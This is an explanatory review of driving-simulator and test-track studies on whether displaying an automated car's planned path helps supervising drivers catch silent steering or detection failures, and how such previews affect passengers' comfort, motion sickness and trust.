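Here d is the distance in meters since the drift began, and b is 0.0000562 per meter. At 60 km/h, the car is 6 centimeters off after two seconds, 25 centimeters after four and 1 meter after eight. He also tried an error that grew in proportion to the distance, but its start was too noticeable. An error that grew with the cube of the distance stayed close to zero at first and then increased too sharply.

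The drawn path reached three seconds ahead, so any offset first appeared at its far end, three seconds before the car got there. A driver who could see errors equally well on the screen and on the road would therefore notice the drift three seconds earlier with the display.

Small errors are harder to see on a small screen, however. Suppose a driver notices an offset of 0.2 meters on the real road but only 0.5 meters on the screen. The car reaches 0.2 meters after 3.6 seconds of drifting. It reaches 0.5 meters after 5.7 seconds, so the tip of the path shows that offset after 2.7 seconds. The display now gives a lead of only 0.9 seconds. In general:

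lead = T − (√c − √a) / (v√b)

T is the preview horizon, v is the speed in meters per second, a is the smallest offset the driver notices on the road, and c is the smallest offset the driver notices on the screen.

| Smallest offset noticed on the screen | Lead over noticing 0.2 m on the road |
|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 3.0 s |
| 0.3 m | 2.2 s |
| 0.4 m | 1.5 s |
| 0.5 m | 0.9 s |
| 0.6 m | 0.4 s |
| 0.7 m | none |

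The lead shrinks as the drift gets gentler. If b were a quarter as large, the driver in the example would notice the error 1.2 seconds earlier on the road than on the screen.

In the simulator, the car was a meter off after about 6.7 seconds instead of the eight given by the formula. Spießl attributes this to how the control program ran inside the simulator and to the simulator's clock. If only the drift ran faster, the lead in the example grows from 0.9 to about 1.3 seconds, because the offset increases from 0.2 to 0.5 meters sooner. If the path also ran faster, the lead shrinks to about 0.8 seconds.

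### Drivers who looked and still missed the error

Before he built the path display, Spießl measured how well people notice a car's mistakes without one. In his Automated Lane Change Test, a simulated car drove itself at 60 km/h on an empty three-lane road. Every few seconds, signs 60 meters ahead appeared and showed which lane the car should be in. At 9 of the 90 signs, the car did the wrong thing, and the driver had to turn the steering wheel toward the correct lane as fast as possible.

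In the first experiment, 28 people took the test seven times, once on its own and six times with another task. They responded in 1.71 seconds on average with no other task and in 2.06 seconds while searching an interactive map. They missed 64 of 1,764 errors, including 26 during the map task and 17 during a phone conversation, which left their eyes free.

An eye tracker recorded where people looked during the four tasks that used a screen. They missed 46 errors during these tasks, and in 36 of those cases they had looked at the road for at least a fifth of a second while the signs were visible. In a second experiment, 29 people also missed 46 errors during screen tasks, and in 41 of those cases they had looked at the road. A display that only draws the driver's eyes to the right place would not have prevented most of these misses.

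The second experiment also compared a steering wheel that stayed still with one that a motor turned as the car steered. People responded 0.6 to 0.8 seconds sooner with the moving wheel, partly because they felt it move. But they were also faster when the car's mistake was to stay in its lane, which hardly moves the wheel. They looked up at the road sooner too, so the moving wheel seems to have kept them more involved in the driving. On the same three tasks, they missed 31 errors with the moving wheel and 50 with the still one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

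The moving wheel also caused false interventions, 132 compared with 19 in the same tasks. Most happened because people held the wheel too firmly while the motor was turning it, and the car registered their grip as an attempt to take over.

### Seven drifts toward oncoming traffic

For the path experiment, Spießl kept the moving wheel and asked drivers to keep at least one hand on it. In an early trial on a straight road, one tester could tell at once when the drift began, even with his eyes closed, because the wheel moved slightly. Spießl therefore put every drift in a bend with a radius of 300 meters, where the wheel turns anyway. This let him test what drivers could see, but it removed a cue that would help them on a straight road.

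The 71 drivers sat in the front half of a BMW 5 Series facing a large curved projection of the road. For 24 of them, the path appeared on the projected road, simulating a perfect augmented-reality head-up display. Another 24 saw it on the center-console screen, drawn over live video of the road. The remaining 23 saw no path.

Each person rode for 32 minutes at a constant 60 km/h along a country road, with no traffic ahead and frequent oncoming vehicles. The car drifted left toward the oncoming lane seven times, four times in left-hand bends and three times in right-hand bends. An oncoming vehicle adjusted its speed so that it would hit the car if the driver did nothing. Drivers knew to take over if something seemed wrong, but nobody had told them what an error would look like.

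The first drift always came when the driver had no other task. Each driver then had six more in a varied order, two with no other task, two while answering questions on the phone, and two while entering a destination into the navigation system. Each pair had one drift on a left bend and one on a right bend. The phone and navigation tasks also came up at other times, so that a task did not always come with a drift.

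The main measure was how far the car was from the center of its lane when the driver began to override the steering. At 0.98 meters, the side of the car reached the lane line.

| | Head-up path | Console path | No path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offset in the first drift | 0.69 m | 1.21 m | 1.29 m |
| Average offset in the six later drifts | 0.55 m | 0.90 m | 0.99 m |
| Later drifts in left-hand bends | 0.58 m | 1.06 m | 1.15 m |
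| Later drifts in right-hand bends | 0.51 m | 0.73 m | 0.83 m |
| No other task | 0.48 m | 0.83 m | 0.98 m |
| Phone conversation | 0.44 m | 0.93 m | 0.92 m |
| Entering a destination | 0.72 m | 0.94 m | 1.08 m |
| Drifts corrected before the lane line (all seven) | 89% | 53% | 37% |

Drivers with the head-up path reacted at significantly smaller offsets than both other groups. In the first drift, 20 of the 24 took over before the car reached the line, compared with 4 of the 23 drivers without a path. The abstract of the thesis reports that drivers recognized errors best with this version and recommends that path displays take this form.

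Even the head-up group used only part of the three-second lead. When the average driver in that group acted, the car was 0.55 meters off center and the tip of the drawn path was already about 1.2 to 1.4 meters off, past the lane line. Spießl gives average response times for left-hand bends (5.81 seconds) and right-hand bends (4.85 seconds) but not for each group. By a rough conversion from the offsets, using the simulator's drift speed, the head-up group acted about 1.7 seconds sooner than the group without a path, and the console group about 0.3 seconds sooner.

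### What the console screen added

Across the six later drifts, the console group reacted 9 centimeters closer to the lane center than the group without a path, but the difference was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation from the spread in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from 6 centimeters worse to 24 centimeters better, so the experiment does not show that the screen was useless.

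The share of drifts that drivers corrected before the lane line looks more favorable to the screen, at 53% compared with 37%, but Spießl reports no significance test for these percentages. In the first drift, 7 of 24 drivers with the console screen corrected before the line, compared with 4 of 23, a difference that could easily be chance.

The console group's results varied so much partly because some drivers hardly used the screen. Among the 22 drivers with usable eye-movement data, time spent looking at it ranged from 0.35% to 67% of the drive, with an average of 13%. Some used it as their main view of the road, and at least one looked at it for more than a minute without a break. The group looked at it less in the phone and navigation tasks, for 7% and 4% of the time.

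The more drivers looked at the screen, the less far they drifted before taking over, with a correlation of about 0.65. In drifts where console drivers had looked at the screen for at least a fifth of a second, they reacted at significantly smaller offsets than the group without a path, though still at larger ones than the head-up group.

That comparison is weaker than the one between whole groups because drivers were randomly assigned the screen but chose whether to look at it. Those who checked it may have been supervising more carefully in general, so they might have caught the drift sooner even without it. An experimenter could separate the effect of checking the screen from that of careful supervision by telling a random half of the drivers to check it at regular intervals.

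The console screen also took attention from the road. Drivers with the console path looked at the road ahead for 63% of the drive, compared with 81% for drivers without a path and 82% for those with the head-up path. While entering a destination, they looked at the road 29% of the time, compared with 36% without a path and 45% with the head-up path. The console screen made no significant difference during this task either, although Spießl had expected it to help most there because it sat next to the screen the driver was already using.

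### Bends, tasks and opinions

Drivers reacted later in left-hand bends than in right-hand bends, although the drift was the same. In a left-hand bend, the car drifts left by steering too sharply, so the path looks like a slightly tighter curve. In a right-hand bend, it drifts left by not steering enough, and the whole path seems to slide toward the other lane, which Spießl thinks is easier to see. Drivers may also be more used to correcting a car that runs wide. With the head-up path, the difference between the two bends was not significant.

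Errors of curvature are the harder case, which matters for displays that draw a path. Console drivers corrected 25 of 72 later drifts before the car reached the line in left-hand bends, and 57 of 72 in right-hand bends.

The phone conversation did not slow drivers in correcting the drift, although it had slowed them in the lane-change test. Spießl's explanation is that the lane-change test required people to read a sign and compare it with the car's behavior, whereas steering back from a drift is closer to a reflex. Entering a destination did delay drivers, because they had to look away from both the road and the path.

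In a questionnaire, drivers rated how helpful the path was from −3 to +3. The head-up version averaged 2.75, significantly higher than the console version's 1.58. About 60% in each group said they would like to drive with such a display every day, and trust in automated systems did not differ significantly between the three groups. The head-up group was hardly more likely than the console group to want its display, despite reacting much earlier, so the console group's interest in theirs is weak evidence that it helped them.

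Neither display changed the number of false interventions, with drivers in all three groups overruling the car unnecessarily about three times each (3.2 with the head-up path, 2.8 with the console path and 3.4 without). Drivers with the head-up path were more sensitive and reacted earlier, but they did not interrupt the car unnecessarily more often. The count includes accidental overrides from gripping the wheel, so it could hide a small difference in deliberate ones.

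### Where the experiment is weak

Sixty of the 71 drivers were men, and the average age was 32. Spießl found no significant effect of gender, but with 11 women spread across three groups, he could have detected only a large effect. Older drivers reacted later. Because of the eye tracker, he excluded people who needed glasses and couldn't wear contact lenses, some of whom might have had more trouble reading a small screen.

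The study used a constant speed of 60 km/h, so it did not test motorway speeds, at which errors are hardest to see on a screen. At 120 km/h, a drift along the same curve would also take the car to the line in half the time.

Seven errors in half an hour is far more than drivers would accept from a real car. Drivers got better with each one, and because every drift went to the left, they could learn what to look for. Some suspected that the tasks were a trap. One man missed the start of a drift while entering a destination and shouted, "Now you got me!" The first drift is therefore the fairest test. It gives the same ranking of the three groups, though with only one measurement per driver. Even then, drivers knew they were testing an automated car and had just practiced taking over.

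The simulator drew the head-up display's path exactly in place on the projected road, without the limited field of view or alignment errors of real hardware. A real head-up display would probably do worse, and Spießl regards his version as a proof of concept.

The console screen was poorly placed, because drivers had to turn their heads far to the right to see it. He suggests that a path shown in place of the instrument cluster might work better, but he did not test one. The console screen's picture was still better suited to catching this error than a typical cluster drawing. Its live image showed the real lane lines, so drivers could see the path leave the lane. A cluster that draws the lane from the misread data would hide this drift from anyone who looked only at the cluster.

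The experiment also did not test a display that shows the wrong path while the car steers correctly. Spießl lists this case as future work, since a driver who trusts the displayed path might then steer the car out of its lane.

### Later tests

Later work has done more to support the head-up result than to test the head-down one. In *Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (2022), a study from the Technical University of Munich, 52 drivers faced one steering fault and one speed fault during a simulated city drive with supervised automation. Those with the head-up display took over sooner and crashed less often than those with a baseline display. Among drivers who avoided a crash, takeovers were no smoother or safer with the head-up display. Many drivers crashed with either display, and the researchers concluded that city driving with such automation needs a backup in addition to the driver.

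*Erprobung einer kontaktanalogen Anzeige für Fahrerassistenzsysteme beim hochautomatisierten Fahren*, by Weißgerber, Damböck, Klaus Bengler and colleagues at the same university, also examined an augmented-reality display for automated driving. Bengler had been the second examiner of Spießl's thesis.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested a planned path on a head-up display with silent failures, but the failures involved hazards in the road, such as a pedestrian stepping out. They also cite an experiment by Louw and colleagues on silent lane-keeping failures, in which drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often. Spießl found a similar delay during destination entry.

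A direct test of the instrument cluster would put three groups of drivers through the same drift. One group would see the planned path over a camera image on the cluster, one would see it in a lane drawn from the misread data, and one would see no path. The difference between the first two groups would show how much of the benefit depends on seeing the real lane lines on the screen.

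## Catching a path that leads into an undetected obstacle

A car that fails to detect an obstacle can stay in its lane until it hits the obstacle. The planned path looks normal, and the only sign of the error is the object on the real road. In Spießl's drift experiment, by contrast, the planned path moved toward the wrong lane.

Drivers who see an obstacle do not always act. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a car whose automation was highly reliable. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead left the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes. The drivers may have expected the car to respond to the object. A planned path could correct that expectation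 if it showed them, early enough, that the car was going straight on.

### Toyota's markers and arrows

A 2019 experiment tested this idea in Toyota's driving simulator, a Lexus cabin inside a seven-meter dome that moves and tilts. All 48 participants came from within the company. The researchers told them to keep their hands off the wheel, watch the traffic constantly because the automation had limits, and take over if necessary.

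The drive covered 25 kilometers of urban expressway in about 20 minutes. Participants spent the first half getting used to the car. In the second half, the car overtook slower vehicles and steered around an object without trouble. At the end, it failed to detect an object in its path and gave no warning.

Half of the participants saw the display described earlier, with three markers above an icon of the car showing its sideways position one, two and three seconds ahead. The other half saw the same icon and lane lines, but with an arrow instead of the markers. The arrow appeared only when the planned path changed, and ran from the car's current position to its new position in the lane.

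Whenever the software detected an object, both displays showed a yellow triangle at a time to collision of 8.2 seconds. When it missed the final object, no triangle or arrow appeared, and the three markers stayed in a straight column.

Both displays were head-up. A projector on the cabin roof put an image of about 200 by 140 millimeters on the simulator screen in front of the driver. Both images were simple enough to show on an instrument cluster, and neither drew anything on the road as an augmented-reality display would.

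| | Markers always shown | Arrow shown when the path changed |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers analyzed | 21 | 23 |
| Avoided the object | 19 (90%) | 13 (57%) |
| Average time to collision when drivers took hold of the wheel | 4.02 s | 2.20 s |
| Average time to collision when drivers overrode the steering | 3.11 s | 2.02 s |

All three differences were statistically significant. At the drive's average speed of 75 km/h, drivers with markers would have started steering about 65 meters before the object, and those with arrows about 42 meters before it.

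With so few drivers, the true difference in avoidance could, by a rough calculation, be anywhere from 10 to 58 percentage points. The researchers also discarded the data of three people in the marker group and one in the arrow group because of abnormal values. If those three had hit the object and the fourth had avoided it, the avoidance rates would have been 79% and 58%, and the difference would not have been significant.

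### What the drivers may have noticed

The researchers think that drivers with markers recognized the danger because the markers did not show the car going around the object, and that drivers with arrows recognized it only when a collision was imminent.

The timing suggests that drivers began responding before a marker reached the object. The furthest marker shows where the car will be in three seconds, so it reaches the object only when the time to collision is three seconds. On average, drivers with markers took hold of the wheel a second before that and began steering at about that moment.

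They may have noticed that the usual evasive move was missing. If the car normally starts to swerve five seconds before reaching an object, the furthest marker starts to move sideways eight seconds before. A driver who knows this pattern could become suspicious well before the markers reach the object.

Drivers with arrows could also have noticed that something was missing, since their display normally signaled an evasive move at the same time. But a column of markers clearly shows that the car's planned path is straight, while a display without an arrow looks empty. Drivers may find it easier to act on a visible plan than on a missing symbol.

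The markers may also have made drivers more engaged in general, since they stayed on the display throughout the drive and drivers could keep comparing them with what the car did. On average, drivers with markers took hold of the wheel 0.9 seconds before they overrode the steering, compared with 0.2 seconds for drivers with arrows. This suggests that drivers with markers prepared to act while still deciding, whereas drivers with arrows often grabbed the wheel and swerved almost at once. The two averages do not cover exactly the same people, because the researchers left two drivers who were already holding the wheel out of the first one.

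The researchers also theorized that a display showing the car's next move might lead drivers to watch over the maneuver as if it were their own. Psychologists have found that people can feel responsible for an action they did not perform if they had a matching thought just before it, and the display might give drivers that thought. The experiment did not measure this feeling. Recording eye movements would have helped to separate the explanations, for example by showing whether drivers with markers looked at the object sooner.

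Each driver encountered only one object that the car failed to detect, so none could learn from earlier failures. This makes the test more realistic, but the main result is therefore based on 44 yes-or-no outcomes. Forty-one of the 48 participants were men, and people who work for a carmaker may understand automation better than most drivers.

The experiment's biggest gap is that nobody drove without a display. The results show that constant markers worked better than occasional arrows, but not how much either helped compared with no display. The arrows might even have made performance worse if drivers learned to wait for them, as some of the Toronto drivers in the study by He and colleagues waited for a beep.

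The researchers also did not report how often drivers took over when the car was correctly steering around an object. In an earlier test with a game steering wheel and a personal computer, some of the same researchers drew the car's future position on the road ahead and found fewer unnecessary interventions. This result is encouraging, but it came from a different display.

### The claim of 56 to 90 percent fewer collisions

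The US Department of Transportation's *Driving Simulation Study Showed Trajectory Pointers in Automated Driving Systems Improved Driver Interventions* (2024) summarizes the Toyota experiment and claims that the displays reduced collisions by 56 to 90 percent. These figures appear to be the shares of drivers who avoided the object, 13 of 23 and 19 of 21. They would equal the reduction in collisions only if every driver would have crashed without a display, and the experiment had no group without one.

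In the experiment, 2 of 21 drivers with markers hit the object (10%), compared with 10 of 23 drivers with arrows (43%), so the collision rate was about 78% lower with markers.

According to the summary, drivers with markers also reacted 82.7 percent faster. That figure compares 4.02 seconds with 2.20 seconds, but those are the times left before the collision when drivers took hold of the wheel, not their reaction times. Drivers with markers took hold of the wheel 1.82 seconds sooner, but calculating what percentage faster they reacted would require knowing when each driver first saw the object.

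### Four displays and six failures

Wang and colleagues' experiment, published in April 2026, included a group without a display. The 48 drivers in the experiment were aged 23 to 42, half were women, and all were familiar with driver-assistance features. They supervised a Level 2 car on a city route in a moving simulator. Before the test, each driver practiced taking over and experienced one silent failure, so everyone knew that the car could miss a hazard.

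Each driver had one of four displays. All the marks appeared on the road scene, as on an augmented-reality head-up display:

- No display: drivers saw only the road.
- Detected objects: labeled boxes marked the pedestrians, vehicles, signs and other objects that the car had detected. In a failure, the hazard had no box.
- Planned path: a green line showed the next three to five seconds of the path, with shading for the space the car needed to stop. In a failure, the line ran through the hazard.
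- Both: drivers saw the boxes and the path together, so they could notice a path crossing a pedestrian who had no box.

Twelve drivers used each display, six by day and six by night. Every driver then encountered six silent failures. Three involved hazards in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and roadworks. In the other three, the hazard was hidden at first. Pedestrians stepped out from behind a parked vehicle or an advertising board, and trees and fences blocked the view of possible cross traffic at a junction.

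The simulator played a recording of a route the researchers had driven beforehand. It paused if the driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of the way. The intervention counted as a success if it came after the hazard, or a clue to it, first became visible and before the collision, a period of about 10 seconds.

A driver could therefore succeed by braking just before impact, too late to avoid the crash on a real road. Drivers in the Toyota experiment had to avoid hitting the object, so the two experiments' success rates measure different things.

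According to the paper's summary table, drivers took over in 186 of 218 events (85%), on average 1.1 seconds before the collision. But 48 drivers with six failures each should produce 288 events, and the regressions seem to use about that many, judging by their degrees of freedom (which depend on how much data a test uses). The paper does not explain the difference.

Light and visibility affected success far more than the displays did. The odds of taking over were about 15 times lower at night than by day, and about nine times higher for hazards in plain view than for hidden ones. A planned path reveals little about a hidden hazard, because a line past a parked van looks reasonable until a pedestrian steps out from behind it.

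The type of display had no significant direct effect on takeover success (p = 0.2). But the experiment was small, and the researchers calculated that it had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it can't show that the displays made no difference.

### An effect through situation awareness

Wang and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to test whether the displays helped indirectly, by improving drivers' situation awareness. They estimated how much higher drivers with a display rated their awareness than drivers without one, and how much more often drivers with higher ratings took over. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, and the rest of the display's effect is the direct effect.

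For the planned path, the first estimate was 0.638 and the second was 0.512, which gives an indirect effect of 0.327. These numbers are on the model's own scale, not in percentage points, and a higher value means a more likely takeover.

| Display, compared with none | Effect on awareness | Indirect effect on success | Direct effect on success | Indirect plus direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.840 | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
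| Planned path | 0.638 | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Both | 0.409 | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

All three indirect effects were statistically significant, and none of the direct effects were. Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays improved takeovers mainly through awareness. For the planned path, however, the direct effect offsets the indirect one, leaving a total of about zero. The direct effect is very uncertain, ranging from −1.0 to 0.3, so the path might have improved or worsened drivers' takeovers overall. It could do harm, for example, by making drivers trust the car more and wait longer before they act.

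The link between awareness and success is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers could randomly assign the displays but not awareness. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended, and someone who had just caught a hazard would naturally report having been aware of it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

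Showing the planned path improved awareness in the paper's mediation analysis, but not significantly in a separate comparison of the groups. In that comparison, only the display of detected objects raised awareness significantly above the level without a display, by 0.61 points when ratings averaged 5.2. The paper's conclusion follows the group comparison and credits the displays with a planned path only with increasing trust.

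Drivers who saw both the planned path and the detected objects rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than drivers who saw only the detected objects. Wang and colleagues suspect that the combined display was too crowded. The displays also affected how early drivers took over, but only the display of detected objects had a significant indirect effect on that timing. The planned path's indirect effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

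Showing the planned path had its clearest effect on trust. Compared with no display, trust was 15.5 points higher with the planned path and 20.8 points higher with both the path and detected objects. Individual ratings ranged from 0 to 91. Drivers gave these ratings right after the car had failed to notice a hazard, so higher trust was not necessarily better calibrated. The display of detected objects did not raise trust significantly.

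The paper is inconsistent about drivers' awareness at night. In the results, drivers rated their awareness 0.25 points lower at night than by day. The discussion and conclusion describe it as higher at night, which the researchers attribute to a "night-time vigilance effect". Drivers did trust the car less at night, and sensors on an arm and a leg more often showed muscles preparing to act. But drivers also took over less often and later at night, which fits the lower ratings better.

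### Reading a path in a photograph

An online experiment in Australia tested whether people can tell from a picture that a planned path is wrong. In it, 394 drivers saw photos of traffic with an automated car's planned path drawn on the road, as a head-up display would show it. The path was green if the car was going to keep its speed or accelerate, yellow if it would cruise, and red if it would brake. The path was safe in some photos and led toward a collision in others. Participants had to say whether a human needed to intervene.

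Participants answered correctly 87% of the time, but they made more mistakes when the path was unsafe, so they were more likely to miss a failure than to interrupt a car that was driving correctly. Answers took 4.8 seconds on average when the path was unsafe and 6.0 seconds when it was safe, including the time to move the cursor and click.

Catching an unsafe path would be harder while driving, because participants had seen examples of safe and unsafe paths, expected errors, and could look at each photo for as long as they liked. The 87% is also based on 3,151 answers, or about eight per person, although the main test had only six photos. The extra answers probably come from two practice photos, on which participants had to correct a wrong answer before they could continue. No group saw the photos without a path, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the path helped.

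Boxes around detected road users didn't affect accuracy or speed. But the boxes were the same in the safe and unsafe photos, so they gave no clue to the failure, whereas a missing box was the clue in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

*Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving* (2024) used videos of 10 to 15 seconds and included a condition without a display. Its 394 participants were probably the same people as in the photo experiment, because the average ages match to two decimal places. They rated the displays but did not decide when to intervene, so the video experiment did not test whether the path would have helped anyone avoid a crash.

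### Paths projected on the windshield

In *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*, Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023) studied how drivers respond to silent failures when the path appears in their forward view. Wang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that projecting the path this way improves takeovers.

*Walking the Line*, a project abstract from Jung's department at Kennesaw State University, describes a simple experiment that would fill the main gap in Toyota's. Participants supervise a simulated car with or without an augmented-reality display of its planned route, and the car may be about to crash without asking them to take over. The researchers were still collecting data when they wrote the abstract.

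Another project from the same department, *GPS Effect on a Take-Over Response from a Level-2 Automated Vehicle*, studies which way drivers steer when they intervene. The researchers expect that a driver who has to avoid a crash at a T-junction will steer in the direction of the displayed route, but they had no results yet. If they are right, a display could help a driver notice the danger but also influence which way the driver swerves. For example, a driver whose planned route turns right might swerve right even when the free space is on the left.

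In the Munich study *Augmented Reality Head-Up Display*, drivers with the head-up display took over sooner and spent a smaller share of their time looking at the instrument cluster. They may have taken over sooner because of what the display showed, because it kept their eyes near the road, or both. The study compared only two displays, and that comparison isn't enough to separate these explanations.

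### What would work on an instrument cluster

None of these experiments showed the path on a head-down screen, and Spießl used his console screen only to test drift. Toyota's picture is the closest to a cluster display because drivers had to relate a small drawing to the real road. The main difference is that they could see it without looking down.

In one way, a missed obstacle is easier to catch on a small screen than a drift, because the driver only has to see whether the planned path goes around the object, not judge a half-meter error. On the true-scale cluster described earlier, which fits 100 meters of road into 100 millimeters at 120 km/h, a two-meter swerve is 2 millimeters wide. That is about 9 arcminutes from the driver's seat, four times the size of the half-meter error.

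Drivers have a harder time seeing whether the car plans to stop, because neither Toyota's markers nor a ribbon based on current speed shows braking. The cluster would also need to mark planned stopping points for drivers to see that the car has no plan to stop behind a stalled truck.

The timing also depends on what the driver looks for. If drivers glance every four seconds and take one second to react, as assumed earlier, a three-second path leaves the average driver no time to steer around the object.

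Noticing a missing warning gives the driver more time. If the cluster normally shows a yellow triangle 8.2 seconds before the car reaches an object, the driver will look at the screen at least once in the following four seconds. A driver who notices the missing triangle at that glance still has more than four seconds until the collision, or at least three after recognizing the problem. For this to work, the driver must have seen the object on the road and know that the car should have marked it by then. The car must also mark objects consistently, because drivers will stop paying attention to a missing triangle if the car often marks harmless objects late.

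The boxes and lines that Wang and colleagues tested are harder to adapt to a cluster. On the windshield, a driver can see at once that a pedestrian has no box or that the path crosses the pedestrian's feet. A cluster that draws only what the car has detected leaves that pedestrian out, so the driver has to look down and notice that someone is missing from the display.

When a hazard appears suddenly, the driver may have no time to check the path on the cluster. Drivers in that experiment took control an average of 1.1 seconds before the collision, and a single glance at the cluster could take nearly all of that time. The displayed path is more likely to help with obstacles visible from far away, such as a stalled truck or a fallen load on the motorway.

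## Effects on comfort, motion sickness and trust

The planned path is usually right, so the driver has no error to catch, but a preview can still change how the ride feels. A passenger who sees a bend coming tenses their neck and leans into it, while someone reading a message reacts only after feeling the push. A preview can also reduce worry, for example when the car is closing in on a queue and the screen already shows where it will stop.

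### Why an expected turn feels better

Hainich, Drewitz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of a Human–Machine Interface for Motion Sickness Mitigation*, describe two leading theories of motion sickness. In one, people feel sick when the motion they sense keeps differing from the motion their brain expects. In the other, they feel sick when they spend a long time unable to hold their bodies steady. Both theories predict that knowing the next movement helps, the first because people then expect the right motion and the second because they can brace in time.

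Drivers are less likely than their passengers to get carsick, probably because they decide when the car turns. In an experiment that Hainich and colleagues cite, people who controlled the motion became 35% less sick than people who did not. Drivers of automated cars give up this control, but they can still know what motion is coming. In another experiment, people moved forward and backward in a straight line. After 15 minutes, those who could predict both the direction and the timing had sickness scores 52% lower than those who could predict neither.

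Supervising drivers need less of this help while they watch the road, because they can anticipate most bends and queues, though not movements the car chooses, such as a lane change on an empty motorway. Passengers absorbed in their phones can't anticipate any of these.

Hainich and colleagues summarize several earlier attempts to warn people of the next movement:

| Cue | Lead time | Effect on sickness |
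|---|---|---|
| Colors on panels in the car doors | 0.5 s before speeding up or slowing down | Not significant |
| Sounds, for people moving along a rail | 1 s before each movement | 17% less on average |
| Lights at the edge of vision | 3 s before each turn | Significantly smaller increase |
| Path drawn like roller-coaster rails on a flight simulator's windshield | Not a timed cue | Significantly less on average |

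Only the last of these experiments showed a path, and it did so on a head-up display. A half-second warning may be too short to be useful, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to show that.

### Light cues on a former runway

Hainich and colleagues tested their own cue in a Volkswagen Passat that drove itself around a former runway at up to 47 km/h. Twenty people each took two rides of about 15 minutes, at least a week apart. They sat in the middle of the back seat, with the rear and side windows covered and a divider in front of them, to simulate a passenger too busy to look outside.

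A light band on each side of the cabin glowed cyan during both rides. On one ride, the band on the side of the coming turn also flashed twice, starting two seconds before the car began to steer. Passengers could see the bands without looking at them, so the display was neither head-down nor head-up. It signaled the direction and timing of the turn but not the car's path.

Passengers rated 16 symptoms before and after each ride. The researchers had planned to test the cues only on the half of the sample most prone to motion sickness. In those eight people, symptoms increased significantly less with the cues (p = 0.039). The effect size, d, was 0.895, meaning the average improvement was about nine-tenths of the typical variation in improvement between people. With only eight people, a rough calculation puts the true value anywhere from about 0.06 to 1.7, so the benefit could be negligible or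 very large.

The eight less susceptible people got no benefit. Their scores rose by an average of 4.4 points without the cues and 6.4 with them, a difference that was not significant.

One exclusion rule also favored the cues. The researchers dropped four of the original 20 people because their symptoms decreased during the ride without cues, which suggested they had arrived with a headache or nerves. They kept people whose symptoms decreased during the ride with cues because the cues might have caused the decrease. But someone can arrive with a headache on either day, and removing the lowest scores from only the ride without cues makes that ride look worse.

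All 16 passengers in the analysis gave the other ratings, which used a scale from 0 to 100. Their rating of how well they knew what the car was doing or would do was 75 with the cues and 20 without them. Their rating of how much the system increased their safety was 71 with the cues and 27 without. A large difference is unsurprising because the passengers had no view out, so the lights were their only advance notice of a turn. They also knew that the study was about motion sickness.

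Passengers would have to look down to see a path on a center screen, which would take away the outside view that helps people predict the car's movements. Hainich and colleagues covered the windows to remove that view. Whether a drawn path more than makes up for the lost view is still an open question.

### Information all the time or only when it matters

The most useful evidence on how a head-down screen affects comfort comes from a simulator experiment with 50 people aged 20 to 38, none of whom had ridden in a highly automated car. They sat in the passenger seat while the simulated Level 4 car drove itself along a 7-kilometer route three times without making a mistake.

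On one ride, the center screen showed only a speedometer. On another, it continuously showed the road users, signs and traffic lights that the car had detected, and announced the next maneuver with a countdown. On a third ride, the same display appeared only in nine complex situations, such as intersections, starting ten seconds before the car arrived. It was visible for 26% of that ride, and the screen showed a short status display the rest of the time.

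During each ride, passengers squeezed a lever harder the more uncomfortable they felt, and afterwards they answered questionnaires. The researchers had divided them into two groups by how much they trusted automated cars before the experiment.

The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings associated with the display after excluding variation explained by the other factors. Researchers conventionally call 0.14 or more large.

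| Rating | Effect of the display | Did the display affect the two trust groups differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort during the ride | 0.14 | No |
| Perceived safety | 0.18 | Yes (0.06) |
| Understanding of the car's behavior | 0.41 | Yes (0.09) |
| Comfort | 0.20 | Yes (0.08) |
| Enjoyment | 0.18 | No |
| Trust | 0.15 | No |
| Predictability of the car | 0.47 | No |

Both versions of the display improved every rating compared with the speedometer alone. The largest effects were on understanding and predictability, which a preview should improve first.

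People who initially trusted automated cars less tended to feel safest and most comfortable with the permanent display, while the more trusting group preferred the occasional one. This may be because doubtful passengers want to keep checking the car. But the dividing line was 65 on a 100-point scale, so the "lower trust" group included people who were fairly neutral. Both groups found the occasional version more attractive, and the lever readings did not differ between the groups.

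Discomfort peaked at intersections and in encounters with other road users, and almost vanished in between. This explains why a picture shown for a quarter of the ride reduced discomfort as much as one shown throughout. A supervising driver may need a constant display, since Toyota's drivers avoided the undetected object more often with constant markers than with occasional arrows. A designer who follows passengers' ratings could therefore remove the picture during quiet stretches, when a supervising driver most needs a reason to keep checking.

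The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the maneuver announcement, because the detected road users appeared along with it. The simulator also did not move, so passengers never felt the announced braking and turning.

### Riding behind an empty driver's seat

Riders in a real car were harder to please. *Assessing Alternate Approaches for Conveying Automated Vehicle 'Intentions'* (Basantis, Miller and colleagues, 2020) studied 37 people aged 25 to 38, who rode two at a time in the back of a Cadillac on Virginia Tech's test roads. The driver's seat was empty, and a researcher posing as another volunteer sat in the front passenger seat with a hidden brake. The car drove at 24 to 56 km/h along routes with turns, roadworks and an inflatable pedestrian.

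The car could not detect anything around it. It followed a recorded route by satellite positioning, and the researchers had programmed the displays to match events on the road, so that riders believed the car was detecting them.

Each rider had one of four setups:

- No display.
- Pictures only: a screen on the back of the headrest in front showed the road, the car's planned path, pedestrians and roadworks.
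- Sounds only: tones marked starting, stopping, accelerating, slowing down and detecting a hazard.
- Pictures and sounds together.

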